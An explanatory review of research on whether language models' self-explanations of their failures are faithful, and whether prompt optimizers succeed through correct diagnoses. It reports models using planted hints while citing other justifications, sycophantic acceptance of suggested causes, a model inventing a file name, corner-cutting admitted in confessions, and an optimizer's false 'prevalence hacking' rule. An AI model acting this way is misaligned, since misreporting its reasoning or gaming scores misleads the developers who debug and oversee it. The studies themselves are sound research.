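*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations that are closer to naming the prompt line suspected of causing a failure. Entity resolution means deciding whether two records, such as two shops' listings for a camera, describe the same thing. Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B did this on ten datasets. They also scored how much each field had contributed to the answer, and they did so in the same reply, before anyone could complain about the answer.

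The researchers removed the highest-scoring fields, from the top 10 percent up to the top 90 percent, and had the models answer again. If those fields had driven the answers, performance should drop quickly. The researchers measured the area under the curve of performance against the share of fields removed, so a lower number means a more faithful explanation. The models' own explanations averaged between 0.15 and 0.32, depending on the model and the prompt. Two established methods, CERTA and LEMON, averaged between 0.03 and 0.09.

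These methods have an advantage because they alter the records, query the model repeatedly and note which alterations matter. CERTA keeps altering a record until the answer flips, which is why its counterfactuals worked 100 percent of the time. Claude's own counterfactuals worked 79 to 83 percent of the time when it changed whole fields. The gap is the accuracy a developer loses by asking the model instead of testing it.

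A model's explanation can still help identify which fields to test, even when it ranks them unreliably. A hybrid method that experiments mainly on the fields the model names came close to the accuracy of the full search and cut the cost by as much as a factor of ten.

The ranking also depended on how the researchers asked. They compared rankings from three styles of prompt using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The averages were 0.61 to 0.66 for ChatGPT-5 but only 0.31 to 0.37 for Claude. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in how the model reached its answer, because one style asked it to reason step by step. But when models scored individual words instead of whole fields, the two sets of scores barely agreed, with an average tau of at most 0.09. A developer who rephrases the question might therefore get a different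 main cause.

Teofili and colleagues also compared explanations of right and wrong answers, which few of these studies do. Claude's explanations were less faithful when its answer was wrong, by 0.47 or 0.48 under two of the prompt styles and by 0.09 when the prompt included ten worked examples. For ChatGPT-5 and Llama, the gap was never more than 0.05.

The result for Claude matters for debugging because developers mostly ask about wrong answers. But it comes from one model on one kind of task, and the measure may underrate good explanations of errors, because removing the field that misled a model could correct its answer and raise its performance. CERTA showed almost no gap on the same measure, though, so this probably doesn't explain all of Claude's gap.

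### Causes that the model doesn't mention

Researchers also test explanations by adding a hint to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)", and comparing the model's answers with and without it. If the model switches to B only when the hint is there, the hint drove the answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that in experiments that gave models hints, the models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. When researchers asked for an explanation, the models generally gave some other justification. The survey compares this with experiments from the 1970s in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that could not have been the real ones.

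These findings come from older models. Planted hints sway newer models less often, so the method is less informative about them. But ordinary prompts also contain accidental hints. In one of Karvonen's cases, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma called a tool with the channel "xqc", the name of a famous streamer. The name was also in the prompt, as the default setting of a different tool. When the researchers changed that default, Gemma stopped using "xqc", which suggests that it had taken the name from the prompt rather than picked a well-known example.

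### Explanations that help predict the model

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Mayne, Kang and colleagues found stronger evidence for self-explanations. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. A model answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model then predicted how the first would answer about a similar patient who differed in at most two features. It predicted once without the explanation and once with it.

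They measured how much of the second model's error the explanation removed:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, for example, it removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30 percent. Every model's explanations raised accuracy, by 4 to 11 percentage points, with gains of 11 to 37 percent.

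The researchers called an explanation highly misleading if all five predictor models got the answer wrong after reading it. This happened in 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, including 7.7 percent for GPT-5.2 and 6.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight ahead and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men.

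This study's findings are compatible with those of the study on decision boundaries. "Age mattered most" can be true and help someone predict the next answer, even if the model cannot identify the age at which its answer would change. Developers usually need this vaguer kind of knowledge. However, neither study looked specifically at failures, and both used short records with a handful of features, whereas a system prompt can contain hundreds of instructions that affect one another.

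### Would another model explain it just as well?

If a model's explanation is good because the model is good at reading, another capable model could read the same trace and explain it just as well. The alternative is privileged access, where a model can use information about itself that an outside observer can't get.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The original explanations were slightly better. For the Claude models, the gain was 30.2 percent with their own explanations and 28.0 percent with the substitutes. Across the five families, the originals' advantage ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and the substitutes provided about 88 to 95 percent of the benefit. Access to their own reasoning text may have helped some models, but Gemma 3 had no such text and its own explanations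 still had a small advantage.

Earlier experiments disagree about whether privileged access exists. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations, and it did better than a second model trained on the same record of that behavior. But Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that the model might have succeeded by simulating its own response to the hypothetical question. That would give it an advantage over an outsider without requiring it to examine its own workings.

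Song and colleagues compared models' judgments about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities the models assign to sentences. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related objection to Binder's result, which is that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and each model is most similar to itself.

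Results from training experiments also conflict. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that a model trained to explain itself did so better than a different model trained to explain it, even when the other model was more capable. Karvonen and colleagues tested a broader set of behaviors and didn't find this advantage. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how prompt edits would affect their own and each other's behavior, using nearly 24,000 examples per training run. Each model's behavior was predicted equally well by itself and by the other model. They suggest that a model's privileged access to itself may be fragile, or may appear only with more training data.

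Temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of each token is, provides a cleaner test because a model isn't told its value unless someone puts it in the prompt. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which models write a sentence and then judge whether the temperature was high or low, while other models judge the same sentence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that models predict their own temperature no better than they predict other models'. They seem to infer it from how strange the sentence is, as any reader could.

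Karvonen and colleagues also show how well an outside reader can do on real conversations. Their system looks for unexpected behavior, including errors, and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, a model invented a file name for a tool call because of an instruction in its system prompt to respond with "NO other text". Without that instruction, the model responded that the file was missing.

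The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behavior occurred. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if the change was 15 points or less. Claude Opus 4.8 judged claims about Gemma by reading the conversation, without running any experiments, and was right about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Three tools that translate Gemma's activations into readable descriptions didn't make Claude's predictions more accurate.

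That 73 percent is probably higher than a developer should expect, because the researchers excluded edits with middling effects and behavior with vague causes. Still, the model that reached it had no access to Gemma's internals. Two Qwen models trained on tens of thousands of these claims came close to Opus at predicting their own behavior but didn't clearly beat it. These results suggest that developers should choose a model that is good at reading text for the diagnosis, whether or not it is the model that failed.

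Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to write explanations in their own words, which is closer to what developers ask for. When other models used these explanations to predict behavior, weak models predicted better, but strong ones predicted worse because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

### Noticing an internal change

Some models can detect changes to their activations. In Lindsey's experiments, researchers added a pattern of numbers representing a concept to a Claude model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Claude models detected the change more often than chance.

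Singh and colleagues argue that this may show only that a model can tell when something is unusual. They added trials in which they used the prompt to push the model toward a concept and left its activations unchanged. In these trials, four open models often reported that someone had altered their activations, despite instructions to distinguish the two cases. The researchers couldn't run this test on the Claude model that Lindsey had used.

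They also reexamined experiments in which models predicted labels derived from their own activations. A simple classifier given only the input did as well as the models. When the researchers removed the link between the labels and the meaning of the text, Llama 3.1 8B scored little higher than it would have by always guessing the most common label.

Training may extend this ability. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that researchers can train models to report some simple internal signals. But even reliable reports of this kind would have limited use in debugging, because detecting a foreign concept in a model's activations doesn't identify the line of a prompt that led to an ordinary mistake.

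### Admitting a broken rule

In *How confessions can keep language models honest*, OpenAI describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write confessions, which are reports on how well its answers followed instructions, including whether it cut corners. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers added the confession step 25 percent of the time while training the model on other tasks.

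A confession is wrong if the model admits a violation that didn't happen or denies one that did. OpenAI reports that confessions are very likely to be accurate, and that most errors come from confusion rather than an attempt to mislead. OpenAI was assessing its own model, but its findings concern failures specifically, unlike most of the evidence on explanations.

Confessions could help developers find failures they would otherwise miss, but they are less useful for identifying causes. A model can admit that it broke a rule without knowing why, as Claude did with the abbreviated variable names.

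### When the developer suggests the cause

Developers often have a theory before they ask. "Did you hang up because of the line about thanks?" is easier to answer than "Why did you hang up?" because the model only has to agree. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) lists sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, among the reasons to doubt a model's self-explanations.

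Karvonen and colleagues measured how often models accept a suggested cause when it is true and when it is false. In one set of conversations, a user described a personal conflict and gave an opinion about who was at fault. In another, an exam question came with a hint. After the model gave the answer that the opinion or hint favored, the researchers asked whether its answer would have been different without that opinion or hint. They knew the correct reply because they had run the model with and without it. The table shows how often each model answered yes. The Qwen models were not trained for this task.

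| Who answered | Opinion mattered | Opinion didn't matter | Exam hint mattered | Exam hint didn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, about itself | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, about Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, about itself | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, about Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

Qwen3-8B accepted almost every suggested explanation for its output, so its agreement was useless as evidence. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B rejected almost all of them, including true ones. When it accepted that an exam hint had mattered, it was usually right, but it missed about four in five of the hints that had changed its answer. Claude Opus 4.8, reading the same conversations, judged what had influenced each model's output better than the model itself did.

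The researchers didn't compare neutral questions with leading ones, so these figures don't show whether the suggestion itself made Qwen3-8B agree. The model may simply say yes to questions of this form. Either way, a developer learns something from "yes, it was the line about thanks" only if the model would have said no to a line unrelated to the failure.

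## Why can a prompt fix work when the explanation behind it is wrong?

A fix that works is only weak evidence for the explanation behind it, because adding a paragraph to a prompt can affect a model in ways unrelated to the diagnosis. For example, the model may work through problems more carefully or change the answer it gives when it is unsure.

A single debugging session can't separate these effects. Prompt optimizers automate what developers do by hand, so researchers can run the whole routine dozens of times, falsify one part of it and see whether the final prompts get worse. In the main experiments of this kind, false information about the errors did little measurable harm. Specific, accurate information seems to help in some cases, but it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from its accuracy.

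### How a prompt optimizer works

Most optimizers that learn from failures repeat the same loop:

1. Run the target model with the current prompt on a small batch of questions.
2. Collect the errors, along with the correct answers or any error messages.
3. Have a model read the errors and write a diagnosis of what is wrong with the prompt.
4. Have a model rewrite the prompt to match the diagnosis.
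5. Score the new prompt and decide whether to keep it.

Lai did roughly the same thing at HOAi, but with one failure and one round. An optimizer also usually has the correct answers, which a developer debugging a live product may not have.

*Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (Singh, Yadav and Blanco, 2026) describes how the best-known optimizers differ. ProTeGi, from 2023, summarizes the errors in each batch and edits the prompt accordingly. It keeps several candidate prompts and chooses among them by their scores on a validation set, a set of questions reserved for comparing prompts. TextGrad, from 2024, repeatedly revises a single prompt, using one model to criticize the outputs and another to edit the prompt. It is named after gradients, the calculations that show how to adjust a model's parameters during ordinary training, because the written criticism similarly shows how to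 adjust the prompt.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced an optimizer for systems that may contain several prompts, such as one for searching and another for answering. In each round, the optimizer picks a candidate system and one of its prompts, then runs the system on a few questions. A model reads the prompt, the trace, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error messages. It judges which parts of the prompt led to success or failure, and rewrites the prompt. The optimizer then runs the new version on the same questions and discards it unless it scores better. It scores the versions it keeps on a larger validation set and adds them to a pool of candidates.

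To choose which candidate to revise, GEPA keeps those with the top score on at least one validation question, removes any that another candidate matches or beats on every question, and picks one of the rest at random, favoring those that lead on more questions. Not always revising the candidate with the best average score keeps the search from using all its attempts on one early success.

GEPA raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini on six benchmarks by 12.2 points, from 53.0 to 65.2. TextGrad raised it by 6.1 points, and MIPROv2, an optimizer that searches for good combinations of instructions and examples, raised it by 5.6. With the small open model Qwen3 8B, GEPA raised the average by 9.6 points. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model's parameters instead of its prompt, raised it by 3.7 points and used about six times as many runs as GEPA, although it did better than GEPA on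 a math contest.

These measurements used held-out questions, so they are good evidence that the fixes work. But they can't show whether the diagnoses were true, because Agrawal and colleagues didn't compare true diagnoses with false ones.

### Diagnosing invented errors

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?*, came closer to that comparison. They had GPT-4 revise prompts for two weaker models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-2-70B-chat, on four tasks: counting objects, following directions, spotting sarcasm and choosing the question that fits an answer. All three models are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

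The researchers gave every method the same kind of starting prompts and the same search procedure, then ran ProTeGi and a variant of it on invented errors. They created these errors by flipping the target model's answers and sampling from the altered set, so GPT-4 might have to explain why Llama had failed a question it had actually answered correctly.

If GPT-4 had been finding the real causes of Llama's errors, giving it invented errors should have produced worse prompts. On three of the tasks, the prompts based on invented errors did about as well as those based on real ones. On object counting they did slightly worse, though the best scores were close. Ma and colleagues reported this comparison only for Llama.

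To see why, the researchers grouped GPT-4's diagnoses for object counting by topic. One of the two largest groups consisted of diagnoses that the target model might not be counting "a" or "an" as one. This group made up 20 percent of the diagnoses of Llama's real errors, 12 percent of the diagnoses of its invented errors and 22.7 percent of the diagnoses for GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4 sometimes gave this diagnosis even when the prompt already explained how to count "a" and "an". From the second round on, more than half of the new diagnoses repeated an earlier diagnosis of the same prompt.

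Ma and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was making educated guesses based on prior knowledge of the task. Someone who had graded many counting exercises could guess the same way, and some of the guesses would be right. But when the model gives the same diagnosis for several different failures, each repetition isn't new evidence that the diagnosis is correct.

A diagnosis may also be repeated because it is right but the target model doesn't follow the new instruction. The failure then continues, and the next diagnosis should be the same. Ma and colleagues found that target models often didn't follow new instructions. When they inserted simple ones, such as to include the word "Alright" in the response, GPT-3.5-Turbo followed them less than 30 percent of the time in most rounds. Llama followed them less than half the time.

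The researchers also tried a method that didn't use errors. They asked GPT-4 to rephrase the best prompts without changing their meaning, then kept the versions that scored highest. On many tasks, this did about as well as the methods that used written diagnoses.

### Rewriting prompts from wrong answers

In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on a more recent model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which both answered the questions and revised the prompts. They used GPQA Diamond (198 difficult science questions), Web of Lies (puzzles in which characters accuse each other of lying) and Multistep Arithmetic (calculations with newly defined operations).

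Each trial started from a basic prompt such as "Answer the given multiple choice question." In each of ten rounds, Claude answered three questions and then revised the prompt. For each configuration, the researchers ran 30 trials without validation, in which every new prompt replaced the old one. They ran another five with validation, in which Claude wrote three candidates per round and the best one replaced the old prompt only if it scored higher on 50 validation questions.

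In the most important configuration, the researchers told Claude that wrong answers were correct. They used the next option on the list for the science questions, a random answer for the puzzles, and the true result plus a random whole number between −10 and 10 for the arithmetic. Claude therefore had to revise the prompt to match answers that were usually wrong. In other configurations, Claude saw no correct answers, or received only the prompt and a request to improve or rephrase it. The table shows results from the trials without validation.

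| What Claude received | Compared with | GPQA Diamond | Web of Lies | Multistep Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, its replies and wrong answers | The same with correct answers | No significant loss | No significant loss | No significant loss |
| Questions and its replies, but no answers | The same with correct answers | No significant loss | Significant loss | No significant loss |
| The prompt and a request to improve it | The original prompt | Significant gain | No significant gain | Significant gain |
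| The prompt and a request to rephrase it | The original prompt | No significant gain | No significant gain | No significant gain |

The last two rows show that new wording alone wasn't enough, but that Claude could often improve a prompt without seeing any failures. So when a developer asks why an agent failed and then gets a better prompt, the improvement may come from the request for a better prompt rather than from the explanation of the failure.

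Tests that find "no significant loss" can still have missed a real one. Melcer and colleagues calculated how likely their tests were to detect a large effect, which they defined as averages differing by 0.8 standard deviations. If individual trials had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, for instance, that would be 4 points. For each comparison of wrong and correct answers, the chance of detecting such a difference was 79 percent with 30 trials but only 12 percent with five. The five trials with validation therefore provide almost no evidence either way, and even the set of 30 could easily have missed a small or medium loss.

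But the researchers made four such comparisons on each dataset. If wrong answers had caused a large loss every time, the researchers would have had a 96 percent chance of detecting at least one. They also repeated the test with a different way of giving feedback and again found no significant loss. It is fairly safe to conclude that wrong answers didn't ruin the prompts, though they may still have been less effective than correct ones.

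Claude did worse on Web of Lies with no answers than with wrong ones, probably because a wrong answer still contains some information. Claude often answered "unknown" when it could have worked out whether a character was lying. A supposed answer of "yes, no, yes" shows that the puzzle calls for definite answers, even when each of them is false.

Melcer and colleagues looked for other signs that the prompts had absorbed the details of individual errors. They extended some trials from 10 rounds to 100, repeating the same 30 questions. With ordinary training, a model would start to memorize those questions, but Claude's score on them stopped improving after the first pass. Claude also didn't learn to give false answers when the researchers trained it on the same false answers throughout. They concluded that the revised prompts mostly help with the task's format and general instructions, and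 rarely include an insight from a particular question.

The study also tested whether it helps to write a diagnosis before the patch, which is the idea behind the separate calls in OpenAI's routine. In one version of the optimizer, Claude described how to improve its answers, then how to improve the prompt, and then wrote a new prompt. In the other, it wrote the new prompt immediately. Writing the diagnosis first helped significantly on Web of Lies, but only in the trials without validation, and it made no significant difference on the other datasets.

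### A false rule that raised accuracy

One of the most successful prompts for Web of Lies contained a false statement about the puzzles, and Melcer and colleagues traced how it got there. The third of the prompt's eight main sections told Claude never to accept "unknown" too early, and said that the puzzles "are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers". In some of them, it is impossible to tell whether a character is lying.

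The researchers tested which section mattered by removing each one in turn and then trying each one alone. They scored every version five times. The third section clearly affected accuracy.

The false statement came from a judge's mistake. The judge in this trial was a second copy of Claude that graded the answers without seeing the correct ones, and Claude based its diagnosis on the judge's comments. In one batch, Claude had answered "unknown" for every character. The judge labeled all three characters in one puzzle, Raymond, Murphy and Sima, as truth-tellers, although the status of one of them could not be determined.

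The next model call turned this into a general diagnosis. The diagnosis was right that Claude gave up too easily, but it also included the claim that the puzzles had definite answers. The call after that produced a recommendation to put this claim in the prompt, and later rounds strengthened the wording.

The rule worked because "unknown" was rarely the correct answer, so Claude was usually wrong when it gave it. The trade-off is easy to calculate for a simpler puzzle about one character. Let q be the share of Claude's "unknown" answers that are correct, and let a be the share of the others that Claude would get right if it had to answer yes or no. Banning "unknown" loses the correct answers and gains some of the others, so it raises accuracy when

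a(1 − q) > q

Suppose Claude answers "unknown" 40 times and is right 10 times, so q is one quarter. The ban loses those 10 correct answers, so it helps if Claude gets more than a third of the other 30 right. Guessing randomly between yes and no would get about 15 of them right, for a net gain of 5. If "unknown" had been right 20 times out of 40, the same guessing would gain about 10 answers and lose 20. The rule is false in both cases but raises the score only in the first.

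Melcer and colleagues call this "prevalence hacking", because the prompt exploits how common each answer is. When the optimizer used the correct answers directly, it had to allow for puzzles whose answer was "unknown", so it usually wrote a gentler and more accurate instruction, such as "try several approaches before giving up". Claude often followed that instruction only partly, still gave up early, and scored lower.

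In this case, the fix worked even though the explanation was false, so it must have worked for another reason. The same could have happened at HOAi. If the model had claimed that callers who say "thank you" always have another question, a prompt based on that claim would have reduced early hang-ups.

### Advice that would help with almost any failure

A wrong diagnosis can also lead to advice that is good for other reasons. Suppose a model attributes an arithmetic error to confusion about the order of operations and adds an instruction to write out every step. The real cause might have been a slip in addition, which writing out the steps could also help with.

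Optimizer-written prompts contain plenty of advice like this. Singh, Yadav and Blanco reproduce a prompt that their own optimizer wrote for a math contest. Its first item, on mistakes in algebra and geometry, is an instruction to double-check every manipulation and write out each step. That advice is sensible for almost any math problem, so a higher score wouldn't confirm that algebra had been the main weakness.

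Agrawal and colleagues provide indirect evidence that much of a revised prompt's benefit doesn't depend on one model's failures. They used GEPA to write prompts with only Qwen3 8B, then gave them unchanged to GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-4.1 Mini gained 9.0 points, about three quarters of its gain from prompts GEPA wrote for it. The two models may fail for some of the same reasons, but the prompts also describe the task in far more detail than the originals did, which could help any model.

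Added text can also change a model's behavior in ways no one would guess from the text's subject. In another experiment, Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal and had it search for harmless-looking additions that would lower GPT-5 Mini's scores on a math contest. It produced a prompt that mixed facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins into the instructions, and accuracy fell from 76 to 10 percent. The researchers read the responses and found that most ended with the placeholder text from the formatting instruction instead of a number. The trivia had changed how the model read the formatting rule, so looking for mistakes in the mathematics would have missed the cause.

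### More candidates to choose from

An optimizer that writes many prompts and keeps the best can make progress even if its diagnoses are poor. Each rewrite changes the prompt somewhat at random, and some changes help. The scoring step finds the helpful changes regardless of why they were made.

Validation could help either by rejecting bad prompts or by giving the optimizer more chances to find a good one. Melcer and colleagues tried to separate these effects on Web of Lies, using the kind of judge that had produced the false rule. They ran 40 new trials without validation and 15 with validation at each setting from one to five candidates per round. With one candidate, validation could only reject a bad prompt, and accuracy did not improve significantly. With five candidates, accuracy was significantly higher than without validation. Most of the benefit in this case seems to have come from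 the extra candidates.

GEPA's ablation shows how much the search can matter when the method of diagnosis stays the same. On four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, GEPA gained 12.4 points, but it gained only 6.1 when Agrawal and colleagues made it always revise the prompt with the best average score. On a test of instruction following, that version scored 30.4 percent, lower than the original prompt's 36.9 percent. MIPROv2 gained about 6.3 points on the same four benchmarks, so GEPA lost its lead over MIPROv2 when it didn't use its usual method of choosing candidates.

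The diagnoses can still help by giving the search reasonable candidates. But a developer who tries six edits and keeps the one that scores best has also run a search. The model's explanation for that edit deserves little extra credit for its success, because the other five edits came with explanations too.

Accurate scores matter more for selecting a prompt than for diagnosing why one failed. In an exploratory test, Melcer and colleagues revised prompts using wrong answers, then selected among them using correct answers in some trials and wrong answers in others. Selecting with wrong answers significantly lowered accuracy on Multistep Arithmetic in one configuration. With only five trials per configuration, the test could easily have missed smaller losses elsewhere.

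### Trying again without a diagnosis

In the simplest case, a bad explanation gets credit because the model would have succeeded on the next attempt anyway. Developers often see this when a rerun succeeds by luck. Researchers study it by giving agents several attempts at a task and comparing an agent that reflects on each failure with one that just starts over.

The best-known method of this kind is Reflexion, from 2023. After each failed attempt, the agent writes an account of what went wrong and reads it before the next attempt. In *Are Retrials All You Need?*, Potamitis and Arora (2025) compared Reflexion with simpler methods that retried without feedback, giving each the same dollar budget. They tested GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B on arithmetic puzzles, programming problems and questions that required combining several facts.

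Asking the model to reason step by step, and repeating the request after each wrong answer, gave the best results for the money on all three benchmarks. It solved 94 percent of the arithmetic puzzles. Reflexion costs more per attempt because the model has to write reflections and then read a growing number of them. Potamitis and Arora expect Reflexion to overtake plain retrying on the programming problems with a larger budget, so their result is mainly about cost.

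Plain retrying also requires a way to recognize a correct answer. A program can check whether an arithmetic expression equals 24 or whether code passes its tests. For the factual questions, the researchers used the hidden correct answers to decide when to stop, which isn't possible in a real product. At HOAi, the agent can't hang up on a caller, learn that hanging up was a mistake and start the call again.

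Renze and Guven (2024), in *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, found more benefit from reflection. They gave nine models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and had them retry the ones they got wrong. In one version, they told the model only that its answer was wrong. In others, the model first wrote guidance for itself, such as keywords, general advice, an explanation of the error or a step-by-step solution.

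Every version, including the one with no reflection, raised every model's scores. Versions with more information, such as explanations and solutions, helped more than those with keywords or general advice. Renze and Guven suggest that a model told only that it was wrong may work more carefully or move on to its second-choice answer.

The design favored all of these methods, though. The models answered again only when they had been wrong, so their scores couldn't fall, and even random guessing would have raised them. They also saw the correct answer while writing their reflections. The researchers deleted the answer from the text, but an explanation or a worked solution could still point to it. A developer's model usually has no such help, so the advantage of fuller explanations was probably larger here than it would be in practice.

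The most careful comparison is in *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which tested three models on two benchmarks. In MiniWoB, agents carry out small tasks on web pages, and in WebShop, they shop for a product that matches a description. Each agent had up to six attempts at a task. On each task, all methods shared the same first attempt, so they differed only in what happened after a failure. Besides Reflexion, *VRL-Bench* adapted two methods that keep notes: Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrites one sheet of advice, and ACE, which adds items to a list. The table shows the percentage of tasks each method solved within six attempts.

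| Benchmark and model | Plain retry | Reflexion | Dynamic Cheatsheet | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 | 85.8 | 89.4 |
| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 | 81.6 | 84.5 |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.0 | 51.0 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 39.0 | 55.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50.0 | 46.0 | 39.0 | 45.0 |

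Every method beat plain retrying in some cases and lost to it in others. With GPT-5.4 nano, Reflexion solved 16 percentage points more of the WebShop tasks than plain retrying did (95 percent confidence interval 8 to 25), but with GLM-4.7-FlashX it did slightly worse than retrying on both benchmarks. These are small, inexpensive models, and the benefit could be more consistent with stronger ones.

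A wrong reflection can harm later attempts by steering them all in the same direction. In one WebShop task, an agent that kept notes on its first failure also failed the next five times. An agent that started over without notes tried a different product and succeeded on its second attempt.

Bai and colleagues studied this effect by varying how often an agent saw its own reflections. They tested GPT-4o-mini on 134 household tasks in a text-based simulator, with up to six attempts. The agent solved 76.1 percent of the tasks when it always saw its reflections, 74.6 percent when it never did, and 81.3 percent when the researchers hid them at random a quarter of the time. With reflections always shown, the agent solved 15 tasks that it missed without them, but missed 13 that it solved without them. Nearly equal totals can therefore hide many cases in which a diagnosis helped and almost as many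 in which it hurt.

### What a correct diagnosis can add

The model may also find the real problem and fix it. Some revised prompts contain information that general advice could not supply. On a benchmark where a system has to search twice to answer a question, GEPA started with a one-line instruction to write the second search query and ended with a prompt explaining that the query should look for what the first search had missed. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question asked about the wider region, the second query should name the region. GPT-4.1 Mini's score on this benchmark rose from 38 to 69 percent.

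A model asked only to improve the original instruction would have had little chance of discovering this, because it wouldn't have known what the first search tended to miss. Melcer and colleagues also found that, on Web of Lies and Multistep Arithmetic, prompts revised using real questions and correct answers did better than prompts revised with only a request to improve them. But the version with wrong answers also used real questions, so the benefit may come mostly from showing the model the task.

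Even Ma and colleagues found some value in the diagnoses. They took prompts that GPT-4 had revised after one or two rounds of diagnosis and searched for better wording without changing the meaning. On most tasks, the best results beat those from the same search on the original prompts. So in some rounds, the diagnosis had added something useful that GPT-4 had worded badly.

The researchers then asked GPT-4 for a narrower diagnosis. It had to find the step where the target model went wrong, break that step into smaller ones, and write an example of a model following the new instructions exactly. In one case, Llama was failing to add up lists of numbers, so GPT-4 told it to add them one at a time. Llama's accuracy on object counting rose from 48.5 percent to 86.0 percent after one revision and 88.5 percent after two. When the researchers removed the example and told Llama to follow the instructions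 strictly, accuracy fell to 38.5 percent. A correct diagnosis may look useless if the target model can't follow the fix.

Singh and colleagues introduced an optimizer, ETGPO, in the same paper that compares the main ones. ETGPO diagnoses many failures before it changes anything. It runs the target model five times on a set of questions, and a second model finds the earliest mistake in each failed attempt and sorts these mistakes into categories. ETGPO drops any category that occurs in only one question, then writes advice for the ten most common, with an example of the mistake and of the correct approach. This resembles the sorting that OpenAI recommends doing by hand.

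ETGPO raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average on six benchmarks from 66.1 to 69.1 percent. GEPA reached 67.7 percent, and ETGPO used about a third as many tokens to write the prompt. With DeepSeek-V3.1, ETGPO reached 77.5 percent, just above MIPROv2's 77.2.

The ablations suggest that specific advice helps. On FOLIO, a test of logical reasoning, the full method raised accuracy from 72.5 to 79.5 percent. Accuracy was 76.6 percent when the researchers cut the advice for each category to one or two sentences, and 77.1 percent when they skipped the sorting and wrote advice from ten raw failures. Most of the gain remained after either change. The shorter advice was also less detailed, so it is unclear whether accuracy fell because the prompt lost useful specifics or just because it was shorter.

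Singh and colleagues also counted failures in the six most common categories on each of two benchmarks before and after the revision, and all but one of the categories shrank. This fits the idea that advice about a mistake makes that mistake rarer, but a prompt that made the model more careful in general would also shrink most categories. The counts also come from the same questions that ETGPO used to write the advice. The evidence would be more convincing if advice about one kind of mistake reduced that kind much more than the others.

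The experiments with false information also have a gap. Ma and colleagues falsified the errors, and Melcer and colleagues falsified the answers, but in both cases the model could ignore them and write sensible advice from its own knowledge. Neither team gave the rewriting step false diagnoses as long and specific as the real ones. Their results show that an optimizer can succeed with bad evidence, but not that it can succeed with any diagnosis.

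Some newer methods try to give the model better evidence. *ContraPrompt* (2026) describes an optimizer that compares a failed attempt at a question with a later successful one and writes a rule from the difference. This is more informative than a failure alone, because anything that appears in both attempts is less likely to be the cause. But the model made the successful attempt after receiving feedback, sometimes only an instruction to think more carefully. The paper acknowledges that the two attempts therefore differ in more than their reasoning. The optimizer tells the model to focus on the reasoning, but that instruction can't show which difference made the second attempt succeed.

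VEX², a method from Bai and colleagues, has a model propose several explanations for a failure and divide the remaining attempts among them. In one WebShop task, an agent had failed to buy the right makeup foundation, although the trace showed that it had selected the requested color, MN4. With five attempts left, the model assigned three to trying a different product, two to checking the options on the current one, and none to repeating the same purchase. On the next attempt, the agent chose MN4 on another product and succeeded.

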